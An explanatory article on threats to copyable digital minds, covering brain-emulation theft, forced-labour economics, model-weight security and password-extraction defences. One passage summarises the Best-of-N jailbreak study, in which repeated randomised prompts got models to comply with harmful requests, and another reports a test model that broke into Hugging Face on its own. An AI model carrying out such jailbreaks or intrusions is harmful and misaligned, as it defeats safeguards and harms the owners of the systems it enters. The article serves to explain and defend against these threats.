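# Security and trust when minds can be copied: threats to brain emulations and other digital minds

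## What is a copyable digital mind?

Whole-brain emulation, often called mind uploading, is a proposed technology in which scientists would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that works as the original brain does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute, a brain-research organisation in Seattle, estimates that doing so is a few decades away. The idea raises security questions because software is easy to copy. If a file held a person's memories, skills and character, a thief could copy it and leave the original in place, then run the copy in secret, put it to work or alter it, and the person might never find out.

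An emulation is a running mind made from a brain scan; some authors call it an "upload", "sim" or "em". "Digital mind" is the wider term for any mind that runs as software, whether it began as a brain scan or as an AI system. Some researchers reserve "digital mind" for computers capable of subjective experience, as in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about theft, since a thief can profit from a mind without knowing whether it feels anything. Each running copy of a mind is called an instance.

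### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the engineering plan that the field still works from, came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model with a body and surroundings to act in.

Present methods of scanning at this level of detail destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that emulation would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Images of dead tissue show which neurons connect but reveal much less about how they behave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a step before scanning, in which researchers record the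 activity of living brains. They then use the recordings to tune the model and later to test it.

Translation turns the images into a model a computer can run. Software lines up the sections and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Modellers still have to work out each cell's type, each synapse's strength, and how the connections change with experience.

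A computer then runs the model, which needs inputs and somewhere to send its outputs. A simple environment could provide both. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* describes a virtual office with a screen and keyboard, where an emulation could answer email and take video calls, or a robot body with cameras for eyes.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a compact mathematical definition, and it turns out to be handy for security. At each moment the brain is in some state, x(t). A rule F takes that state together with the current input I and produces the next state:

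x(t+1) = F(I, x(t))

A second rule, G, turns the state into outward behaviour, O(t) = G(x(t)). A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation. It becomes an emulation when its F also matches the brain's, so that it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. An exact match is unrealistic because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a tiny error would grow until the model and the brain diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

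To emulate a brain, builders need to know its parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another, but not how the brain produces a thought. There must also be a level of detail below which the finer physics stops mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and write that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Most of the workshop's participants expected to find that level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

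### Emulations, trained AI and neuromorphic AI

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which is not an emulation of the diarist however well it imitates them. The diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain, so the model can learn only the style and stated opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. A thief who stole the emulation would therefore get everything the person remembers, including what they never wrote down, rather than roughly what is in the diary.

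Trained AI systems are not modeled on a particular person, but like emulations, they are vulnerable because they are files that somebody can copy and run.

Neuromorphic AI sits between the two, borrowing mechanisms from the brain without reproducing any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom expected it as a by-product of emulation research, because engineers could use partial results about neural circuits for pattern recognition or AI long before anyone had a whole brain to run. "Neuromorphic" also describes a kind of chip whose circuits are laid out more like neurons than like a conventional processor. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, uses the word in this hardware sense and contrasts such chips with clocked digital ones. But neuromorphic AI can also run on an ordinary processor, and an emulation of a particular person might one day run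 on a neuromorphic chip.

### What an operator can do with a stored mind

The operator is whoever controls the computer, and therefore the state x and the rule F. Most of the operator's powers follow from the definition of a copyable digital mind. A saved state is a file that holds x at one moment of a mind's life, along with anything else a machine needs to start the mind from that moment.

| Operation | What the operator does | Nearest thing for a person in a body |
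|---|---|---|
| Copy | Duplicates the state and the rule on another machine | None |
| Pause | Stops applying the rule | Coma or general anaesthesia, though the body goes on ageing |
| Save | Writes the current state to a file | None |
| Rewind | Loads an earlier state in place of the current one | Amnesia, which removes some memories and leaves the rest of the person older |
| Speed up | Applies the rule more times per second | None |
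| Edit | Alters the state or the rule | Drugs, brain surgery |
| Isolate | Chooses every input and blocks every output | Solitary confinement |
| Delete | Erases the state | Killing, unless a saved state or another instance remains |

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an employer who trains one emulation for a job and then copies it a million times. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that one scan is enough for any number of copies, and that duplicating software ought to cost much less than scanning another brain. The copies start out identical and then diverge as their experiences differ.

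Saving a digital mind means making a copy but not running it. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of subjective time. Subjective time differs from clock time because emulations can run at different speeds. Hanson's "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a year in just under nine hours.

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg described how rewinding might let an emulation risk its life, die, and restart from its last backup, losing only the memories formed since. An employer could also rewind workers on a schedule. Carl Shulman, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, suggests replacing each worker after a short period with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that its loyalties have no time to change. Hanson forecasts that deletion would be just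 as routine, because most work would be done by "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of a working day and that are deleted or retired at the end of it. He expects emulations to see this as forgetting rather than dying, though that depends on whether a copy is the same person, which philosophers dispute.

Even in Karnofsky's relatively optimistic scenario, where digital people have full legal rights, the company that owns the server may pause them once a prepaid contract expires. Digital people could also be isolated. In Kent's thought experiment, an emulated person lives in an entire simulated world inside a sealed computer, and no outsider ever looks in. Unlike a prisoner in solitary confinement, this person has no physical body that others might search for.

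The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a manager who can "directly adjust an AI's individual psychological parameters" (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). Such editing is probably harder than it sounds. An operator can copy, pause or delete a mind without knowing how it works, but making someone more obedient without wrecking them requires knowing what the parts do, and emulation appeals to engineers because it doesn't require that knowledge. Hanson therefore assumes that only a limited set of tweaks will be available. Crude edits would require less knowledge. If a model were detailed enough to include the brain's signalling chemicals, an operator could imitate a drug by changing a number.

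### Assets, attackers and credentials

Security engineers begin by asking what there is to protect and from whom. An asset is anything valuable enough to protect. For a digital mind, the assets include the saved state, the secrets and skills inside it, and the hardware it runs on. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that a group of copies might earn its living from know-how they all carry, and that a single act of piracy could wipe out its value. An asset may also be a person, in which case, they write, piracy can amount to kidnapping.

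An attacker is anyone who tries to use, take or damage an asset without permission. Outsiders may break in, but an emulation's operator may be a worse danger because the operator already has access. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, observed that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, and that illicit copying might leave no trace. Anyone who takes a copy of a digital mind without permission, including the operator, commits mind theft.

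A credential is anything that proves identity or gives access, such as a password, a cryptographic key, a device, or a fingerprint. Copying a mind also copies any credentials that exist only as memories.

Ordinary operating systems keep separate permissions for reading, running and changing a file. Reading a mind means inspecting the stored data without starting it. A thief who does this has all the data, but a brain model has no labelled entry for a bank password, and there may be no known way to find one among the synapses. The thief could get around this by running the mind and questioning it. Changing a mind means altering its data, which an attacker might do to the victim's only instance or to a stolen copy the victim doesn't know about. These permissions apply only on the machine that enforces them, so someone who can read the whole of an unencrypted file can copy it to another computer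 and run or change it there.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

Bostrom and Shulman say that a brain emulation would be conscious if it were faithful enough. They accept the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that a system has conscious experience if it carries out the right computations, whether in neurons or in silicon.

Karnofsky supports the same conclusion with an old thought experiment. Electronic devices replace a person's neurons one at a time until none remain. Each device receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves exactly as before. If the person's experience had faded along the way, they would have noticed, and noticing would have changed something they said or did. Since the devices guarantee that their behavior doesn't change, their experience did not fade. The weak point is the assumption that the person would notice the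 fading. An opponent can answer that the rebuilt brain would go on reporting vivid experience even if the experience had faded, because the devices fix its reports.

*Everything and More*, by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), gives the fullest statement of the opposing case as it applies to emulation. It sets out a biological theory, due mainly to Ned Block, on which consciousness arises from the interchange of information between electrical and chemical forms and depends on the specific neural hardware that humans have. Part of the support comes from a memory experiment in which subjects briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If the experimenter then points to a row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. If the experimenter asks for as many letters as possible, they still name only three or four in total. Block infers that they saw all twelve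 consciously but could report only a few, and that consciousness is therefore distinct from availability for report and reasoning. Other researchers interpret the result differently. Even on Block's interpretation, it counts against particular functional theories, and showing that only neurons can produce consciousness would take much more. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still viable, and he grants that two of its main rivals are favorable to emulation.

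Mandelbaum's paper raises two separate worries, though Chomanski summarizes it as calling for much finer copying, perhaps below the level of the neuron. One worry is that chemistry missing from the wiring diagram, such as serotonin and dopamine, affects how a mind functions. A more detailed model could include this chemistry, though it would be more demanding, and participants in the Oxford workshop already expected to need some of it. The other worry is that consciousness requires the biological material itself, in which case adding detail to a digital model wouldn't help. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* compares a consciousness that exists at the level of biochemistry to photosynthesis, since a simulated chloroplast makes no sugar.

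In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether an emulation would be conscious, and no experiment had settled the question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Milinkovic and Aru's view that brains compute partly with continuous quantities, such as ion flows and electric fields, and that consciousness may need this kind of computation, whatever the material. If they are right, the same emulation might lack experience on an ordinary processor but have it on a suitable analogue chip. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that no evidence could support the stronger claim that biology is special in itself. Most experts in the *Futures with Digital Minds* survey thought conscious computers were possible in principle, though the recorded objections included the possible need for a biological substrate.

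### Which threats need a conscious victim

Much of the danger does not depend on whether an emulation has experiences like the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom rank emulations by how much they reproduce. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. A "social role-fit emulation" can do all the tasks of a normal human job, and at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell which of the two is answering them. A "mind emulation" has experiences of the same kind as the original. Only the last, they argue, depends on the philosophical assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials.

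To steal secrets, a thief needs a copy that has the victim's memories. If the copy recites an account number, the thief has the number, whether or not the copy is conscious. Impersonation requires a role-fit copy, which only has to convince the victim's bank or family that it is the victim.

Whether uploads would do unpaid work is more contentious. Mandelbaum suspects that wanting something involves feeling a certain way, so uploads without feeling might lack desires and never do anything on their own. Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as its source, and that employers have never needed to know whether their workers' motives are real. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that Mandelbaum means a copy of the wiring alone, which might well be much less active than its source. Mandelbaum and Hanson are therefore discussing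 different machines. An upload that does a full day's work is worth stealing even if it feels nothing, while one that lacks motivation would make a poor slave, as its owner would see when it failed to work.

Torture is different, because a mind that feels nothing cannot be hurt. Part of the wrong in forced labour also depends on experience. Running a stolen emulation is theft from somebody else even if the emulation feels nothing, and it is also slavery if the emulation can feel. The emulation's own testimony would not settle whether it can. Karnofsky observes that an imagined digital copy of himself would insist that it was conscious, just as he would, and an accurate emulation would say so under either theory.

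## Why would anyone steal a mind?

Hanson lists four things emulations would fear from mind theft: torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Most of these correspond to ways a thief could make money. A thief could question a copy until it gave up its secrets, put it to work without pay, or sell skills that someone else had spent years and a lot of money developing. Torture could help with any of this, and some thieves might want it for its own sake. Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, takes the worst case from Richard K. Morgan's novels, where a sadist gets hold of a bootleg copy of someone and tortures it, or thousands of duplicates of it, forever.

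Hanson raised this worry before his book. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he warned that if pirates stole a single copy of a person, millions of copies might end up working as slaves in hidden places. He also pointed out that torturing an upload would leave no direct physical evidence.

### Taking a copy

The science-fiction writer Nigel Seel, whom Prisco quotes, compares a scanned mind to money in a bank. Both are electronic records that the owner trusts an institution to guard. But a bank theft is easier to notice and put right, because the balance drops, the owner complains, and the bank can often reverse the transfer or refund the loss. Copying a saved state leaves the original file unchanged. A log might record the copying, but an operator who stole the copy would also control the log.

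Even an owner who discovers the theft cannot undo it. A bank can stop accepting a stolen password, but the owner has no similar way to revoke a stolen mind's knowledge and skills. If the police find one stolen copy and delete it, the thief may have others. Because a file does not age, the thief can also start a copy decades later, when computers are cheaper and the original is dead.

Bostrom and Shulman write that piracy can amount to kidnapping. If so, the victim is the new instance, which wakes up in the custody of someone it never agreed to work for. The original may be at home, unharmed and unaware, so there may be no missing person to report.

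Bostrom and Shulman tentatively extend their point about shared know-how to whole states, which might lose much of their wealth to a single pirate. This could happen even if the pirate left every file in place. Suppose a small country gets all its income from the work of a million copies of one brilliant engineer. Each copy costs 10 an hour to run and sells its work for 40, so the country clears 30 million an hour. A pirate abroad gets a copy, duplicates it, and offers the same engineer's work for 15. To keep its customers, the country has to match that price, which cuts its income by five-sixths, to 5 million an hour.

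Most of that loss is a gain for customers everywhere, who now pay less for engineering. The world as a whole becomes poorer only if the threat of piracy stops people from paying to train engineers. But the country still bears the loss, and the engineer's copies may no longer earn enough to live as they did.

### How much stolen work would earn

Forced labour is the motive that economists have argued about most. If the computer, power and cooling for one emulation cost 10 an hour to run, and a thief pays the same rate as everybody else, the thief's hourly profit is whatever the copy's work sells for, minus 10. The last column of the table adds an assumed 2 an hour for guarding the copy and hiding it from the police.

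| Price of an hour's work | Cost of hardware | Thief's profit | Profit after guarding and hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | −1 |

Hanson expects prices to fall towards the bottom row. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he gave a formula for an emulation's wage: the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If work sells for more than this, people make more copies until the price falls back. A slave owner gains only the difference between what the worker produces and what the worker costs to keep, so slavery near subsistence "offers little profit", he said. He added that high wages had enticed slavers in the past.

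The training term in the formula helps explain which minds a thief would pick. Suppose training a worker costs 1 million and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Training then adds 0.1 to the cost of each hour if the owner makes a thousand copies, and 10 if the owner makes only ten. Stealing the common worker therefore saves a thief very little, while stealing the rare specialist saves a training cost that, for honest competitors, is as large as the cost of hardware. Hanson also expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them, which would leave even less reason to steal an ordinary worker.

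How much profit remains depends on how far wages fall. In his summary of the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. On the figures above, that range is 10 to 40, which includes the profitable top row of the table. He assumes that about a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and that about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available. Before those numbers are reached, there would be less competition, and an emulation might sell its work for nearly what a human charges. A slaver would therefore profit most in the first years, when laws and defences would also be new.

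Copying in bulk could make up for a thin margin, but it would be hard to hide. A million stolen copies, each making a profit of 1 an hour, would bring in 1 million an hour but need 10 million an hour of computing, with all the electricity and cooling that requires. The thief must also find buyers. If free emulations sell an hour for 11, a thief can undercut them by at most 1 before losing money, so customers willing to pay a tenth more to avoid stolen labour could leave the thief with no profitable sales. A commenter on Hanson's blog similarly argued that with margins this small, even a minor legal obstacle would make free labour the only option.

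Low wages don't protect someone whose value lies in what they know. The value of a bank director's secrets doesn't depend on what office work pays. Low wages don't deter a sadist either, because a sadist isn't trying to make a profit, and the cheap hardware that pushes wages down also makes torture cheaper.

### Would most emulations be slaves anyway?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks low wages would save very few emulations from slavery. He predicts that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He expects ordinary people to feel little sympathy for emulations, and legal systems to reflect that attitude. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would choose whatever was most profitable.

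In Caplan's view, a selfish owner's only reason to treat a slave well is ignorance of what the slave can do. A slave who could pick twice as much cotton has good reason to hide it, so the owner may have to offer rewards to find out. If the slave's mind could be copied, the owner could instead run a few dozen copies, threaten them with death unless they excelled, and record the results. Every later copy would have to match that record or be punished.

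The dispute had begun over pain. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain as a punishment, which suggests that it doesn't motivate such workers well. Caplan answered on the economics website Econlib (2016) that employers avoid pain because their workers would quit, which slaves can't do. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson noted in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had called the productivity of Soviet and Nazi slaves "normally low". The scientists' work shows that people can do difficult work under terror, but one famous success is little evidence of the usual result.

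In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson draws on a quick review of the economic literature and treats slavery as a bundle of separate rights over another person's pain, actions and income. Under what he calls full control, the owner holds all these rights and uses pain to force simple, unpleasant work such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Owners of domestic servants and skilled workers more often let them decide the details of their work and keep some of their earnings. Other owners let slaves choose their own jobs but demanded payments from them as debtors, or sold them their freedom for a ransom. Hanson expects most jobs for emulations to be complex, which makes full control wasteful. He thinks the milder arrangements would earn an owner little more than an ordinary loan or contract, because slavery hurts motivation.

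To show that slaves were usually a minority, Hanson's post puts them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and in the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of the post's statements were simply wrong. The figure for the South is certainly wrong. In the 1860 census, enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the slaveholding states, and more than half in South Carolina and Mississippi. A society can run mostly on slave labour where the main crop suits it. The important question is therefore whether an emulation economy would resemble a cotton plantation or an engineering office, and Hanson's argument about complex jobs is a better guide to that than his percentages.

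Caplan's other main argument, in a later post for Econlib, is that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers earn their employers, because a worker who can credibly threaten to quit can demand a larger share. How much that share is worth depends on the gap between the price of the work and the cost of the hardware, which also determines what a thief earns. If an hour's work sells for 40 and the hardware costs 10, there is 30 to divide, but only 1 if the work sells for 11.

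A slaver could also profit by never letting workers rest. Hanson told io9 that an emulation who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen costs three times as much per working hour as a copy who works for eight hours and then ends. If running an emulation costs 10 an hour, the first costs 240 a day and must earn at least 30 per working hour to cover that, while the second needs only 10. But honest firms could make the same saving with spurs, short-lived copies who agreed to the arrangement, and Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. If he is right, competition would remove the slaver's advantage and leave other emulations with much less free time.

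Consent might then mean less than it does now. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Caplan similarly imagines owners picking docile people to copy so that they needn't spend anything on frightening them. Hanson doubts that employers would want docility so much. He found that psychologists group it with passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. That is some evidence against docile emulations doing most jobs, but it comes from people who are free to leave.

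An owner would also have trouble monitoring the emulations. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, observed that a human who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would experience nearly three years in a day. Caplan's tests would work best on tasks that stay the same, and a worker with that long between inspections would probably have moved on to something new. The owner could appoint other emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust them.

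Hanson's point about motivation applies less to a thief than to an open slave owner, because a stolen copy may not know it was stolen. The thief controls everything the copy sees and hears. If the copy wakes in what looks like its usual office, with a plausible task and deadline, it may work as willingly as the original would. If it grows suspicious, the thief can reset it to the moment it woke. This deception requires a convincing office and wouldn't suit work that depends on contact with real colleagues, but for short, self-contained tasks the thief might not need to use pain.

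The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, describes a similar case. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first successful scan of a human brain, taken from a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. Courts rule that Acevedo has no right to restrict what people do with the scan, so anybody may copy it and set it to work. The emulated Acevedo cooperates best when operators lie to him about the date, so that he thinks he is still in the hopeful early years of brain emulation. The story is fiction and so isn't evidence, but it describes mass forced labour that involved no theft, since the courts had made the copying legal.

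### Stolen AI models

The closest real precedent for mind theft is the theft of AI model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with the right software and enough computing power. RAND, an American research institute, published the standard study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. Its reasoning is similar to Hanson's fear of lost investments. A developer spends heavily on data, algorithms and computing to produce a file that a thief can use directly.

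The study identifies 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says RAND sorted them into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. An attacker might exploit an unfixed software flaw, for example, or log in as an employee. RAND then estimated which attackers could carry out which attacks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. RAND also defined five corresponding security levels, each meant to protect against stronger attackers than the level below.

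A real leak had already happened by then. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on the internet forum 4chan. Meta had been sharing them only with approved researchers. It sent takedown requests but had no way to get back the copies people had already downloaded.

The laboratories have since written standards of their own. Anthropic introduced a stricter one, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and designed it mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a large file, copying them out under this limit would take long enough for someone to notice. The limit might work even better for an emulation, since a detailed model of a brain would probably take up more space. The February 2025 version of Google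 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research.

Thieves can also get much of what they want without stealing the file. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to question Claude and train their own models on its answers. A later RAND report lists 44 ways to steal the insights that developers use to build their models. It notes that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents. Attackers may not be human, either. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, on its own (CBS News, 2026).

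Theft of a person's mind would be worse in most ways than theft of a model's weights. A developer whose model leaks can train a better one, and within a year or two the stolen model may be worth little. A person's skills also go out of date, but their private memories may not, and they cannot train a replacement for themselves. An emulation would also reveal far more of an individual's secrets than a model's weights would. However, a person is harder to copy from their outputs. Someone could train a useful rival to Claude by asking it thousands of questions, but a model trained on a person's emails or diary would fall short of an emulation.

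As far as anyone knows, stealing a model's weights is also a crime against only a company. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree, so a stolen model might be a victim too. That possibility would be much harder to dismiss for an accurate emulation of a person, and a thief might frighten the original person into obeying by threatening to hurt the copy.

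RAND's framework treats the developer as the rightful owner and is designed to keep others out. This makes sense for model weights, because the developer may run as many copies of its own model as it likes. An emulated person would also need protection from the operator, who could meet the highest of the five security levels and still start a second copy of that person at any time.

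## Could a stolen mind protect its passwords and secrets?

A thief may want a copy of a bank director's mind mainly for help getting into the bank's accounts, or a copy of an engineer's mind for help getting into a company's servers. How far the thief gets depends on the credentials required, which security engineers sort into what a person knows, what they have and what they are. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical building whose guards check all three by asking for a secret key, a hardware token and a bodily trait. An attacker who captures an employee can steal the token, fake the trait and force the employee to reveal the key. Cryptographers call the use of force to get a key a rubber-hose attack.

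Someone who copies the employee's mind never has to touch the employee, but also gets less than a kidnapper would.

### What a copy carries with it

A copy of a person's mind contains everything the person knows, including passwords, PINs and the answers to security questions. It also contains the private jokes and shared memories that convince a friend on the phone that the caller is genuine.

Stealing a brain scan doesn't give the thief the person's physical possessions, such as a security key kept in a desk, though the copy knows where the key is and which PIN unlocks it. An emulation's possessions may be files. If its cryptographic keys are on the same server as its saved state, a thief can take both at once.

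A brain scan does not record a person's fingerprints or irises. If a designer gives an emulation's virtual body fingerprints, a thief can copy them with the rest of the data. But Bojinov and colleagues list behavioural traits that some systems use for identification, such as typing rhythm, signature and gait. These depend heavily on the brain, so an accurate emulation with a suitable body would probably reproduce them. A bank that recognises a customer's typing would then accept the copy too. The customer could not easily fix this, because changing how one types or walks is much harder than changing a password.

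### Reading the file or questioning the mind

Searching a stolen file for a password would be hard, because the traces of one memory are probably spread over many synapses that also help store other things. Future researchers may learn to read these traces, and a thief can keep the file until they do. Waiting would be little use for getting a password that the owner will soon change, but it could expose a secret that would still be embarrassing in fifty years.

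Questioning a running copy avoids the problem, since the copy's own brain finds the memory.

Hanson suggests a method somewhere between the two. He thinks emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states of activity. That would reveal what a mind was thinking at the time, but not the rest of its memories. A questioner could still mention the password and wait for the copy to think of it, even if the copy refused to speak.

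A thief could get a password from a stolen copy without the copy knowing that anyone was questioning it. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes. Anyone who stole such an archive would have a state from less than five minutes before any given login, and could start the copy from that state, show it an imitation of the login page and record what it typed. Ordinary phishing is similar, but its victims can notice an odd web address or phone the bank. The copy would already have decided to log in, and any call it made would go to the thief.

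### Asking again and again

If the first attempt fails, the thief can load the saved state and try again. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. All n attempts then fail with chance (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this comes to about 95%.

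| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If each attempt has a probability p of extracting the secret, then as a rule of thumb the thief needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of success. When p is 1%, that is 300 attempts. If each lasts an hour for the emulation, they use as much computing as running one emulation at human speed for twelve and a half days. At a thousand times human speed, the thief could run them one after another in 18 minutes.

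A human prisoner can remember earlier questioning and learn to recognise tricks, but a rewound copy meets every trick for the first time, while its questioner keeps notes. If the copy reveals in one attempt that it trusts its sister, the questioner can open the next with a message in her name. The chance of success may therefore rise with each attempt, in which case the formula would underestimate the danger.

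It can also overestimate the danger, because attempts on the same saved state are not independent. Unless the software adds random noise, an emulation's next state depends only on its current state and its input, so asking the same question in exactly the same way will always produce the same answer. The thief has to vary the story, the voice or the setting, and even then every run starts from the same character. Suppose half of all people would give in on 2% of attempts, and the other half never would. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen victim is only about 50%, and further attempts hardly help.

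Current language models offer a rough test, since they can start every conversation from the same state. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sent models harmful requests they were supposed to refuse, repeating each one up to 10,000 times with random changes such as scrambled letters and stray capitals. GPT-4o complied with at least one version of 89% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with at least one version of 78%. The success rate rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts for a single value of p, as one would expect if some requests were much less likely to succeed than others. The models were not guarding passwords, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well a person would resist, but the experiment shows that a defence which nearly always works can fail against someone who can keep making fresh attempts.

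The thief also has to recognise the right answer, since a copy under pressure may lie. If the password unlocks an encrypted file that the thief already holds, the thief can test every answer in private, but a bank may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Comparing answers from several runs would help, because a frightened copy that invents a password will probably invent different ones in different runs, whereas the real one stays the same. Someone who had memorised a decoy in advance could defeat this comparison, but not in runs where the copy believed it was logging in as usual, because it would then type the real password.

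An attacker cannot extract a secret that the mind never held, however many times they rewind it. In that case p is zero, so the formula gives zero for any n.

### Keeping secrets out of the mind

The simplest defence is therefore never to learn the secret. Many people already let a password manager generate long random passwords that they never look at, but they usually memorise the master password that opens it. A hardware security key avoids this weakness. When the owner logs in to a bank, the bank sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it with a cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. The bank then checks the signature. The owner never sees the cryptographic key, so they cannot reveal it, even under torture.

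A stolen copy might still get someone else to use the device. It would have the owner's manner and memories, so it could call the owner's assistant and ask for help with an urgent payment. An emulation that used such a device over a network would also have to prove which copy it was.

Splitting a secret among several holders protects it even if one of them gives in. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the secret is 7, the owner can choose the line y = 7 + 3x, which has height 7 where x is 0, and give one holder the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two holders can work out the line and recover the 7. A single holder has only one point, and for every possible secret there is a line through that point. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock,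 so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. With curves instead of lines, the owner can require three or more holders to combine their shares.

An emulation that divides a secret among several holders would be safer choosing friends with different characters than its own copies, even if it trusts the copies. A trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the others, because they share the same weaknesses. Whoever divides the secret must also avoid remembering it. A device could do the dividing, or the emulation could rewind itself to a state from before it saw the secret and delete any archives made after that state.

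Replacing credentials after a theft makes the stolen ones useless, but the owner may never discover the theft. Even if discovery takes only a day, a thief running at a thousand times human speed would have nearly three subjective years to question the stolen mind. Owners would do better to change credentials on a schedule, or to use codes that expire within a minute. New credentials also don't protect encrypted files that a thief has already downloaded, since the old password still opens those copies.

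A duress signal raises an alarm while the victim appears to obey. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that switches off the siren and quietly alerts the police. A mind could memorise a similar code for its bank. The thief could not rewind the bank, so one use of the code might be enough to freeze the account. Bojinov and colleagues suggest that a login system could also look for signs of duress by monitoring the voice or the electrical conductance of the skin. An emulation has skin only if the software simulates it, and whoever controls the software controls the skin's readings. Both methods also require the victim to know that something is wrong. A thief could try different pretexts with an imitation of the bank until one kept the copy calm, then use that pretext once with the real bank.

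These defences suit passwords and keys, which an owner can store elsewhere or replace, but not memories of an affair, a diagnosis or a friend's confession. Unless the stored mind itself is encrypted, a thief who gets a copy also gets those memories.

### A password its owner cannot recite

Bojinov and colleagues tried to create a password that a person could use but could not reveal. They relied on implicit learning, which is how people learn to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they do it. Participants played a game resembling Guitar Hero, in which circles fell down six columns and the player pressed the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. The game sped up or slowed down to keep players at about 70% correct.

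Most of the circles followed a hidden sequence of 30 keystrokes. The designers used only sequences in which every ordered pair of different keys appears exactly once. This made all keys and pairs equally common, so players were less likely to notice a pattern. There are about 248 billion such sequences, so one chosen at random is about as hard to guess as a random 38-bit password. Training took 3,780 keystrokes, or 30 to 45 minutes.

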